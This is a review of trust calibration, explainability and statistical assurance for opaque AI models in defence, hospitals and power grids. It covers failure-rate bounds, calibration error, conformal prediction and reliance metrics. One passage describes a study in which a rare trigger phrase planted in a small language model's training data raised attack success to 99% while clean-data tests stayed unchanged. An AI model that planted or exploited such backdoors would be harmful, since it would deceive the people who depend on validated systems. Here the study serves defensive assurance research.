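# Trust Calibration and Explainability of Black-Box AI in Defence, Healthcare and Critical Infrastructure

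## Trust, reliance and opaque models in high-assurance settings

Trust calibration means matching a person's or an organisation's trust in an automated system to how well that system performs. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for describing in human terms how an AI model reaches its outputs. The two subjects meet where people depend on black-box models, which turn inputs into outputs in ways their users cannot inspect or cannot understand. Research on trust in automation took shape in the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and some users followed advice that was plainly wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the field from that period and finds that it still has no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

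### Three decisions

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs, is the third leading cause of death in US hospitals, according to *Beyond the Alert* (Biesack, 2026). Its early signs are scattered among vital signs, laboratory results and medical history, where busy staff can miss them. *When every minute matters* (Ya Libnan, 2026) describes COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego Health that continuously examines more than 150 variables per patient. When such a system raises an alert about someone who does not look very ill, the hospital has to decide whether to act. A false alert takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary treatment, while dismissing a true one delays treatment by hours.

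An officer looking at a machine-identified target has less time. The US military's Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it a formal "program of record" in March 2026 (Hudson, 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the system's help in the first 24 hours of that year's US-Israeli campaign against Iran. That is an average of at least one target every minute and a half across the whole operation. Former officials cited by O'Connor thought that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*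 concludes that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

Congestion arises on an electricity grid when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can sometimes relieve it by switching, which means changing how lines connect at a substation so that the power takes another route. Switching costs little, but there are far too many possible combinations to check by hand. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT that recommends switching plans for the coming day or hours. Control room operators can accept or reject these plans. The Swiss operator, Swissgrid (2026), has gone further in automating a different task. Its AI tool chooses and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance, fully automatically, while operators check on it regularly.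 Swissgrid made the main decision to rely on the tool earlier, when it put the tool into service.

Defence, healthcare and critical infrastructure are high-assurance settings, where failure can kill or cause major damage, so regulators or the operating organisation demand evidence of safety before deployment. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines assurance as justified confidence. Engineers of conventional critical software, in aviation for example, gain that confidence by writing down safety requirements, refining them at each stage of design and verifying the product against them. Developers of machine-learning models train on data, measure the errors, adjust and repeat until the results are good enough. McDermid and colleagues judged that the standards in 2021 gave no basis for assuring systems built this way.

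### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reserves the word for the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. A nurse who could confirm sepsis at a glance would not need to trust an alert, and someone with nothing to lose from a wrong alert would not be trusting it.

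Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output, whatever the person's attitude to it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which is shaped by beliefs and in turn shapes intentions. Those intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of making oneself vulnerable. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload or self-confidence. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to engage it, and an officer with a queue of targets may approve one that he doubts. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

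A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs the task under the conditions of use. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that the task needs to be stated. In their terms, a person trusts a model to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers, protecting privacy or treating groups of people equally, and a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The contract includes the context, because a model that classifies medical samples well when they resemble its training data may do badly on samples with unusual features. The question "Do you trust the AI?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the AI is trusted to do and in what context.

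People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the resulting failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, such as accepting wrong advice. In one of Lee and See's cases, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Disuse is under-reliance, which includes rejecting correct advice, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the condition is. For example, suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a condition, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy patients. Staff then receive 108 alerts, 99 of them false, and soon learn to ignore the detector. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse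 for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering what it leaves the operator to do.

Whether someone relies too much on an aid depends on the standard used. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses the standard of a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when doing so will increase gains or reduce losses. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) judges each case separately and treats reliance as appropriate if the person followed the model when it was better than they were, or did not follow it when it was worse. The two standards can give different results. An operator who accepts a plan from a tool with an excellent record, and sees no sign of trouble, has behaved sensibly even if the plan turns out to be a rare bad one,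 yet a case-by-case count may record this as over-reliance. Formal measures of reliance differ in how they classify such cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice while disregarding contrary information, is one cause of over-reliance. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". It can produce errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the shortcut often serves people well, since the aid is often right. A related problem is complacency, in which people pay less attention to what the automation is doing. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010)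 found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it.

### Why the aim is matched trust

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". If a friendlier screen layout, for example, makes users more willing to accept all of a system's advice, they will accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice. Whether that helps depends on how often the system errs and how much harm an error does, and in a high-assurance setting the harm from a single error can outweigh many small gains.

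It is also not enough for trust to be right on average. Suppose that 90 of every 100 switching plans are safe, and that an operator, knowing this, follows 90 of them chosen at random. On average, he will follow 9 of the 10 unsafe plans and reject 9 safe ones, even though his acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy. Lee and See therefore ask for resolution and specificity as well as calibration, which is the overall match between trust and capability. Resolution means that a large change in capability brings a large change in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function of the system at a particular time.

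The cause of trust matters as well as its level. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. Their test is whether the person's trust would change if someone made the model better or worse. They give the example of a model with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so polish correlates with quality, but a user who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions deteriorated. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. This distinction matters to hospitals and armed forces because models deteriorate in use through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives later. Distrust is also warranted if the model's inability to do the job caused it, and Jacovi and colleagues consider producing such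 distrust one of the proper aims of explanation.

On their account, warranted trust has two sources. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the model's actual reasoning and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It amounts to trust in the evaluation, and is only as good as the match between the test cases and future cases.

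Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibration suits every decision to which researchers now apply it. Calibration assumes that a correct answer exists and somebody can know it, that the standard for judging the system stays fixed, and that the options and goals are settled beforehand. A switching plan comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since engineers can calculate how much power each line will carry. Targeting meets them only in part. There is a correct answer to whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, but whether destroying it brings the war nearer to an end is a separate question, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address it at all. Benk and Sokol do not say that trust is irrelevant. An officer still needs to know when to believe the identification, though he cannot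 judge from that alone whether the strike is wise.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) separates three reasons why people may be unable to see into a model. A company or state may deliberately keep the model's workings secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to follow them, or the opacity may arise from machine learning itself and the scale at which it has to operate. Burrell wrote about applications such as credit scoring and spam filters, but all three kinds of opacity also occur in defence, healthcare and critical infrastructure. A vendor may treat its sepsis model as a trade secret, an armed force may classify its targeting software, and few nurses or grid operators have studied statistics.

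Each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. A contract or a law can give an assessor access to a secret model, and training or expert help can make up for missing knowledge. Neither helps much when a model is opaque because of its scale. One alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, such as a small decision tree that applies a few yes-or-no tests in turn. Jacovi and colleagues note that a lay reader who does not know what sound reasoning in the field looks like will still not gain intrinsic trust by reading the tree.

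Being able to inspect a neural network is not enough to understand it. The network passes its input, as numbers, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output. Training adjusts all the weights over very many examples to reduce the network's errors. Each weight therefore has a value that worked in combination with the others on the training data, and nobody chose it for a reason. A doctor who suspects sepsis can point to a racing heart and a low temperature. Someone inspecting a network that predicts sepsis may find no single number that means "the heart rate is worrying", because heart rate has been combined with the other inputs in a great many sums. McDermid and colleagues add that a model's structure may not match the features a person would use, which is one reason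 why noise too faint for a human to notice can make some image systems misclassify an object.

### What explanations are for

Most methods for explaining opaque models are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure, run after training, produces an account of the model's output. Feature attribution, a common form, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. How good an explanation is depends on who wants it and why. McDermid and colleagues list six reasons for wanting one, four of which correspond to distinct jobs in high-assurance work.

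An operator wants help with one case. A nurse responding to an alert, for example, needs an explanation of that alert immediately. The explanation succeeds if she follows correct alerts and rejects incorrect ones more often than she would have without it, whether or not she likes it or feels more confident.

A developer wants to find faults, knows the model, and has time to go through thousands of cases. Explanations are worthwhile for her if a few of them reveal that the model has been relying on a scanner's label instead of the lungs, even if the rest are useless.

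An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent safety engineer, judges an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assessor must consider the whole range of conditions the system will meet, and needs faithful explanations, meaning ones that accurately describe what the model did. McDermid and colleagues warn that explanations that look more rigorous or complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust.

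Someone affected by a decision, such as a patient who was refused treatment, may want to contest it. They turn to the explanation afterwards to find out whether there was an error and whether the decision had good grounds.

An explanation that works for one of these jobs may not work for another. The attribution that led the developer to the scanner's label may mean nothing to a nurse who has only a minute to read it. An explanation that helps the nurse may be too simplified for the assessor, who can learn little about the next thousand alerts from even a faithful account of one. The patient needs a justification, but as McDermid and colleagues observe, XAI methods only describe how a prediction came about: an input carries a large weight because it helped the model get accurate results in training. If she asks why that input should count against her, the answer has to come from the people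 who chose the data and trained the model.

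## What testing can establish about an opaque model

An organisation that cannot inspect a model can still test it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. For many opaque models, such tests provide most of the available evidence. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on this kind of record extrinsic. The resulting numbers can describe the whole model, such as an upper limit on its failure rate, or a single output, such as 90% confidence in one patient's diagnosis.

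### An upper limit on the failure rate

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 independent test cases in a row without a failure. If the model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. The usual standard of 95% confidence means ruling out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

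Even a model that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim. The cases must also be independent. Thirty thousand frames from one drone flight do not count as 30,000 independent cases, because a model that misidentifies a truck in one frame will probably misidentify it in the next.

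If the developers retrain the model after a failure, the count has to start again, because retraining can change every weight in the network. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a repair to conventional software may introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence that it did not.

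Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation of the probability that the system will go on working. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. An observer who starts with a high opinion of the system will get higher probabilities, but mostly because of that opinion. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that before testing begins.

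*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with an assessor's prior beliefs. As runs without failure accumulate, confidence that a given number of future runs will succeed can approach certainty, because the software may contain no faults. A single failure rules out that possibility, and later successes can then raise the guaranteed confidence only to a limit below 1. Machine-learning models nearly always make some errors, so their assessors can seldom rely on a model being free of faults.

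### Why aircraft and reactor targets are out of reach

An ordinary test programme can support a claim of one failure in a hundred or a thousand, but safety targets for aircraft are far stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1B* puts the acceptable probability of each failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. Littlewood and Strigini consider such a figure reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

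A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, so its target is a probability of failure per demand, or occasion when it has to act. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the target as 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B in England and 10⁻⁹ for the proposed UK version of the EPR, a newer reactor design.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
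|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cases | 300 cases |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
| 10⁻⁷ per demand (Sizewell B) | 30 million demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per demand (proposed UK EPR) | 3 billion demands |
| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

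Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control system receives about ten inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. An X-ray model is more like the slow system because a computer can process an archive of images quickly, but somebody still has to establish the right answer for each image. Littlewood and Strigini found that by 2011 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and how the answers were marked. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the marking program fails to detect a certain kind of failure, a billion clean runs cannot justify near-certainty that such failures are rare.

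Adding a second model usually reduces failures by less than multiplying the two failure rates would imply. If two models each fail once in 10,000 cases, and the system fails only when both do, it would fail once in 100 million cases if the failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written versions of a program brought a much smaller improvement, partly because an input that causes one version to fail tends to be hard for the others too. Training two networks on the same images is another reason they may fail on the same cases.

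Because of these limits, regulators have not relied on testing alone. A draft UK nuclear guideline of 1991 told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets manufacturers use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. That process suits software whose parts engineers can trace to written requirements. Developers do not build machine-learning models that way, so an opaque model lacks much of the evidence that makes up for the limits of testing in conventional software.

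Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate that does not require access to the model's internals. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability, and testers would calculate an upper limit on the actual one. The tool makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each changed version. It fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. This can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the curve still fits far from the observed scores. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the results came within 1% of exact calculations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not fit every kind of input and that the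 certificate does not cover deliberate attacks.

### Confidence in individual outputs

A failure rate is an average over many outputs, but an operator has to decide about a single output. Many models attach a confidence to each output, which would help if it were accurate. Confidence calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model gives 100 outputs a confidence of 90% and 75 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on those outputs.

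Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin the tester finds the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Bins with more outputs count for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that, besides the 100 outputs above, the model gives 300 outputs a confidence of 60%, and 174 of those (58%) are right. The gap in that bin is 2 points, and the overall error is (100 × 15 + 300 × 2) / 400 = 5.25 points, or 0.0525. The average looks acceptable, but the 15-point gap is among the high-confidence outputs, which an operator is most likely to follow.

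A low calibration error does not make a model useful. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the sick from the healthy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, known as discrimination, alongside expected calibration error (ECE). Both openly available language models in that study were strongly overconfident on medical questions. Adjusting a single number, the "temperature", removed most of the calibration error. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme but leaves the model's first choice unchanged, so the model gives the same wrong answers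 with less confidence.

A user can also ask a language model how sure it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% right and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, with 88.6% right. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but overconfidence raised its ECE to 0.094.

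The differences between specialties were larger. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread may be chance. Boie and colleagues mistakenly interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was always right would have the same ECE.

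Clinicians cannot count on having the right answer among the options they consider, as exam candidates normally can. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 questions from the same question bank and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some of the five models tested kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. The test is not quite fair, because the questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, but a cautious model should still avoid high confidence in the options that remain. In a separate test, they kept the right option and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84% correct and was slightly underconfident. Boie and colleagues measured 91% with different questions and prompts, so even one model's accuracy on one question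 bank depends on the details of the test.

Larger models are not reliably better calibrated. The bigger versions of GPT-5 did better than the smaller ones in the study by Boie and colleagues. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (November 2025) also found that size helped among older models such as o1, though the larger ones remained overconfident. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about medical images, found that all of them were overconfident and that the larger ones did no better.

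### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and its confidence with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. In the common "split" version, a hospital that wants 90% coverage from a diagnostic model would proceed as follows.

1. It sets aside patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training, say 999 of them.
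2. For each patient, it calculates a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It puts the 999 scores in order and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n patients, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, it calculates the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis whose score does not exceed the threshold.

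If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for a blood clot, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, the set contains all three, so the doctor can see that the model is uncertain.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the new patient's true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so the method suits opaque models.

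But the 90% is an average over all patients. Coverage could be 95% for nine-tenths of them and 45% for the rest. If that tenth are children, or people with a rare condition, the sets will omit the right diagnosis for most of them even though overall coverage is still 90%. The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each group if it knows which groups matter and has enough patients in each.

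High coverage is also easy to achieve with uninformative sets, because a set that lists every diagnosis always includes the correct one. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, the sets met their coverage guarantee in every test, but they narrowed the choice usefully only where the model was accurate.

### When to hand a case to a person

Operators can use calibrated confidence to decide which cases a system handles alone. Suppose an error costs 100 units, a human review costs 5, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the system acts alone with confidence c, the expected cost is 100 × (1 − c). This is below 5 only if c is above 0.95, so the system should act alone above that level and refer all other cases to the reviewer. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost.

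Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, the expected loss from a review is 5 units plus 2 for errors, and the threshold falls to 93%. The threshold would fall further if reviewers tended to agree with the confidence the system displayed. Boie and colleagues suggest that calibrated scores could trigger human review, but warn that no threshold suits every use, because a higher threshold withholds more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

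An overconfident model makes the rule unreliable. If a model is 15 points too confident, outputs with a confidence of 97% are right only 82% of the time. Following the rule and acting on such an output without review has an expected cost of 18 units, more than three times the cost of a review.

Under the zero-failure bound, a tester needs about 60 consecutive error-free outputs above the rule's threshold to confirm that such outputs are wrong less than 5% of the time. If the loss from an error is set at 10,000 units instead of 100, as it might be when a false identification could lead to a strike on civilians, the threshold rises to 99.95% and the tester needs about 6,000 consecutive error-free outputs above it. Few organisations will have that many cases with confirmed answers.

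### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Test results carry over to real use only if the test cases resemble those met in practice. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%. Both results are correct for their test sets, and either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results to match that ratio. For automatic trains, Wiesbrock lists the conditions that a train may meet, such as weather, signals and road crossings, and how likely they are, so that testers can draw cases in realistic proportions.

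Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In the earlier false-alarm example, 1% of patients were sick, and only 9 of the detector's 108 alerts were right. In a specialist ward where 10% are sick, the same detector would produce 180 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 90 would be right. A confidence of 50% in each alert would be accurate in the ward but far too high in the general hospital.

Reweighting works if the testers know which differences matter. With an opaque model they may not, because the model may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't reliably do so elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with neural networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of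 Health. A network could identify which institution an image came from almost without error, so a model trained on both collections could score well partly by recognising the source. In three out of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the institutions that supplied their training data.

COVID-19 models had the same problem. Developers often took images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to identify infected patients. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that such models had used text markers outside the lungs and performed much worse on images from new hospitals.

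Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have exposed these shortcuts, because those images contain the same clues. The failure rate, calibration error and conformal coverage can all look good. Had the model been a small decision tree, a radiologist could have seen a branch that split images by hospital. Users of an opaque model may discover the problem only when another hospital uses it, as happened with a widely used sepsis model that performed worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported.

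*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) formalises this problem as a theorem. It considers two models that differ only in how they weight one input, which is always zero in the test data. The first model ignores that input and the second gives it a large weight. Since the weight multiplies zero, both models produce the same outputs throughout the test, and no measure of accuracy, calibration or coverage can distinguish them. The second model goes wrong when the input is no longer zero in use. In the paper's demonstration, its accuracy fell from 82% to 41%.

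Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure requires access to its internal structure, which a company selling the model through an online service may refuse to give. Their proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, not that they are common, and it covers only tests on the original kind of data. A tester who suspected the unused input could switch it on and find the fault without looking inside the model, but would first have to know which of thousands of inputs, or combinations of inputs, to try.

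An adversary can deliberately create a weakness that tests on clean data may not reveal. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training data of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Conformal coverage on clean data stayed between 88% and 90%, the same range as without the planted phrase, but the success rate of attacks that used the phrase rose from 39% to 99%. Even without tampering, a military opponent can choose decoys and camouflage that were not in the model's training data. A failure rate measured in random trials is therefore a poor guide to how the model will handle inputs chosen to make it fail.

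Ordinary changes in the data also weaken the guarantees. In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict which messages from war-reporting channels on Telegram would be widely forwarded. With a conformal target of 90%, coverage fell from 93% in January 2026 to 82% by May as the news changed, and the share of confident but wrong predictions rose from 2% to 9%. Five types of model showed a similar decline. On a standard breast cancer dataset, coverage by two of the strongest methods fell to between 64% and 73% for the cases least like the training data.

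If an organisation knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can reweight the calibration data and restore much of the guarantee, but this does not work for cases unlike any it has collected. It can also monitor the inputs themselves, which does not require waiting for correct answers. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that measures how far new inputs have moved from the original data and withholds predictions when the difference is too great. It cut errors by 28% but left some cases without a prediction.

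## Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately

Tests of a model show how much people should rely on it. To measure how much they actually rely on it, researchers can ask people how much they trust the model or record what they do with its advice. The two methods often give different results because trust is an attitude and does not always match reliance, which is a behaviour.

### Why questionnaires are not enough

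A typical trust questionnaire asks people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425²) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks the advice and finds it correct will follow it despite a low trust score.

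Reliance can also change while reported trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. But when people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time with the highlighting and 30% without. That difference was only just statistically significant.

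Even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, a trust score could not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because someone who trusts it completely will also follow it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected ratings of trust, confidence, mental effort and similar impressions. Raees and Papangelis regard these ratings as evidence of how people perceive a system, which does not establish whether they rely on it appropriately.

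### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose an analyst examines 400 drone images and decides whether each one shows a missile launcher. After giving her own answer, she sees the AI's answer and may change hers. The two answers agree on 300 images, and she keeps hers. They differ on the other 100, and she switches to the AI's answer on 65 of those.

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's advice, here 365 out of 400, or 91%. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, here 65%. The agreement rate makes the analyst look almost wholly dependent on the AI, although she reached 300 of the 365 matching answers by herself. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) criticise agreement rates for this reason in *Under what influence*. In their four medical studies, with 330 clinicians, agreement between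 people and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied greatly between tasks.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a grid forecaster expects peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, the AI predicts 1,200 and the forecaster settles on 1,150, the weight of advice is 150/200, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. For a yes-or-no question, only these two values are possible.

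Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice shows whether changing an answer improved it, so researchers also need to know whether the person or the AI was right. For example, if actual demand turns out to be 1,050 megawatts, the forecaster's first estimate was wrong by 50 and the final one by 100.

### Eight combinations of answers

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them.

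| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
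| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view, which ten of the 22 experiments used, is based only on the advice and the final answer. It therefore counts the first row as over-reliance, even though the person had made the mistake before the AI repeated it. The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, distinguishes all eight combinations. Its labels are easy to misread. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means abandoning a wrong answer to follow correct advice, which the other two views count as a success.

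Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which another ten experiments used. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at the start. If all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the final answer differs from both the first answer and the advice, the person relied on neither. The remaining four combinations yield two measures:

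- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

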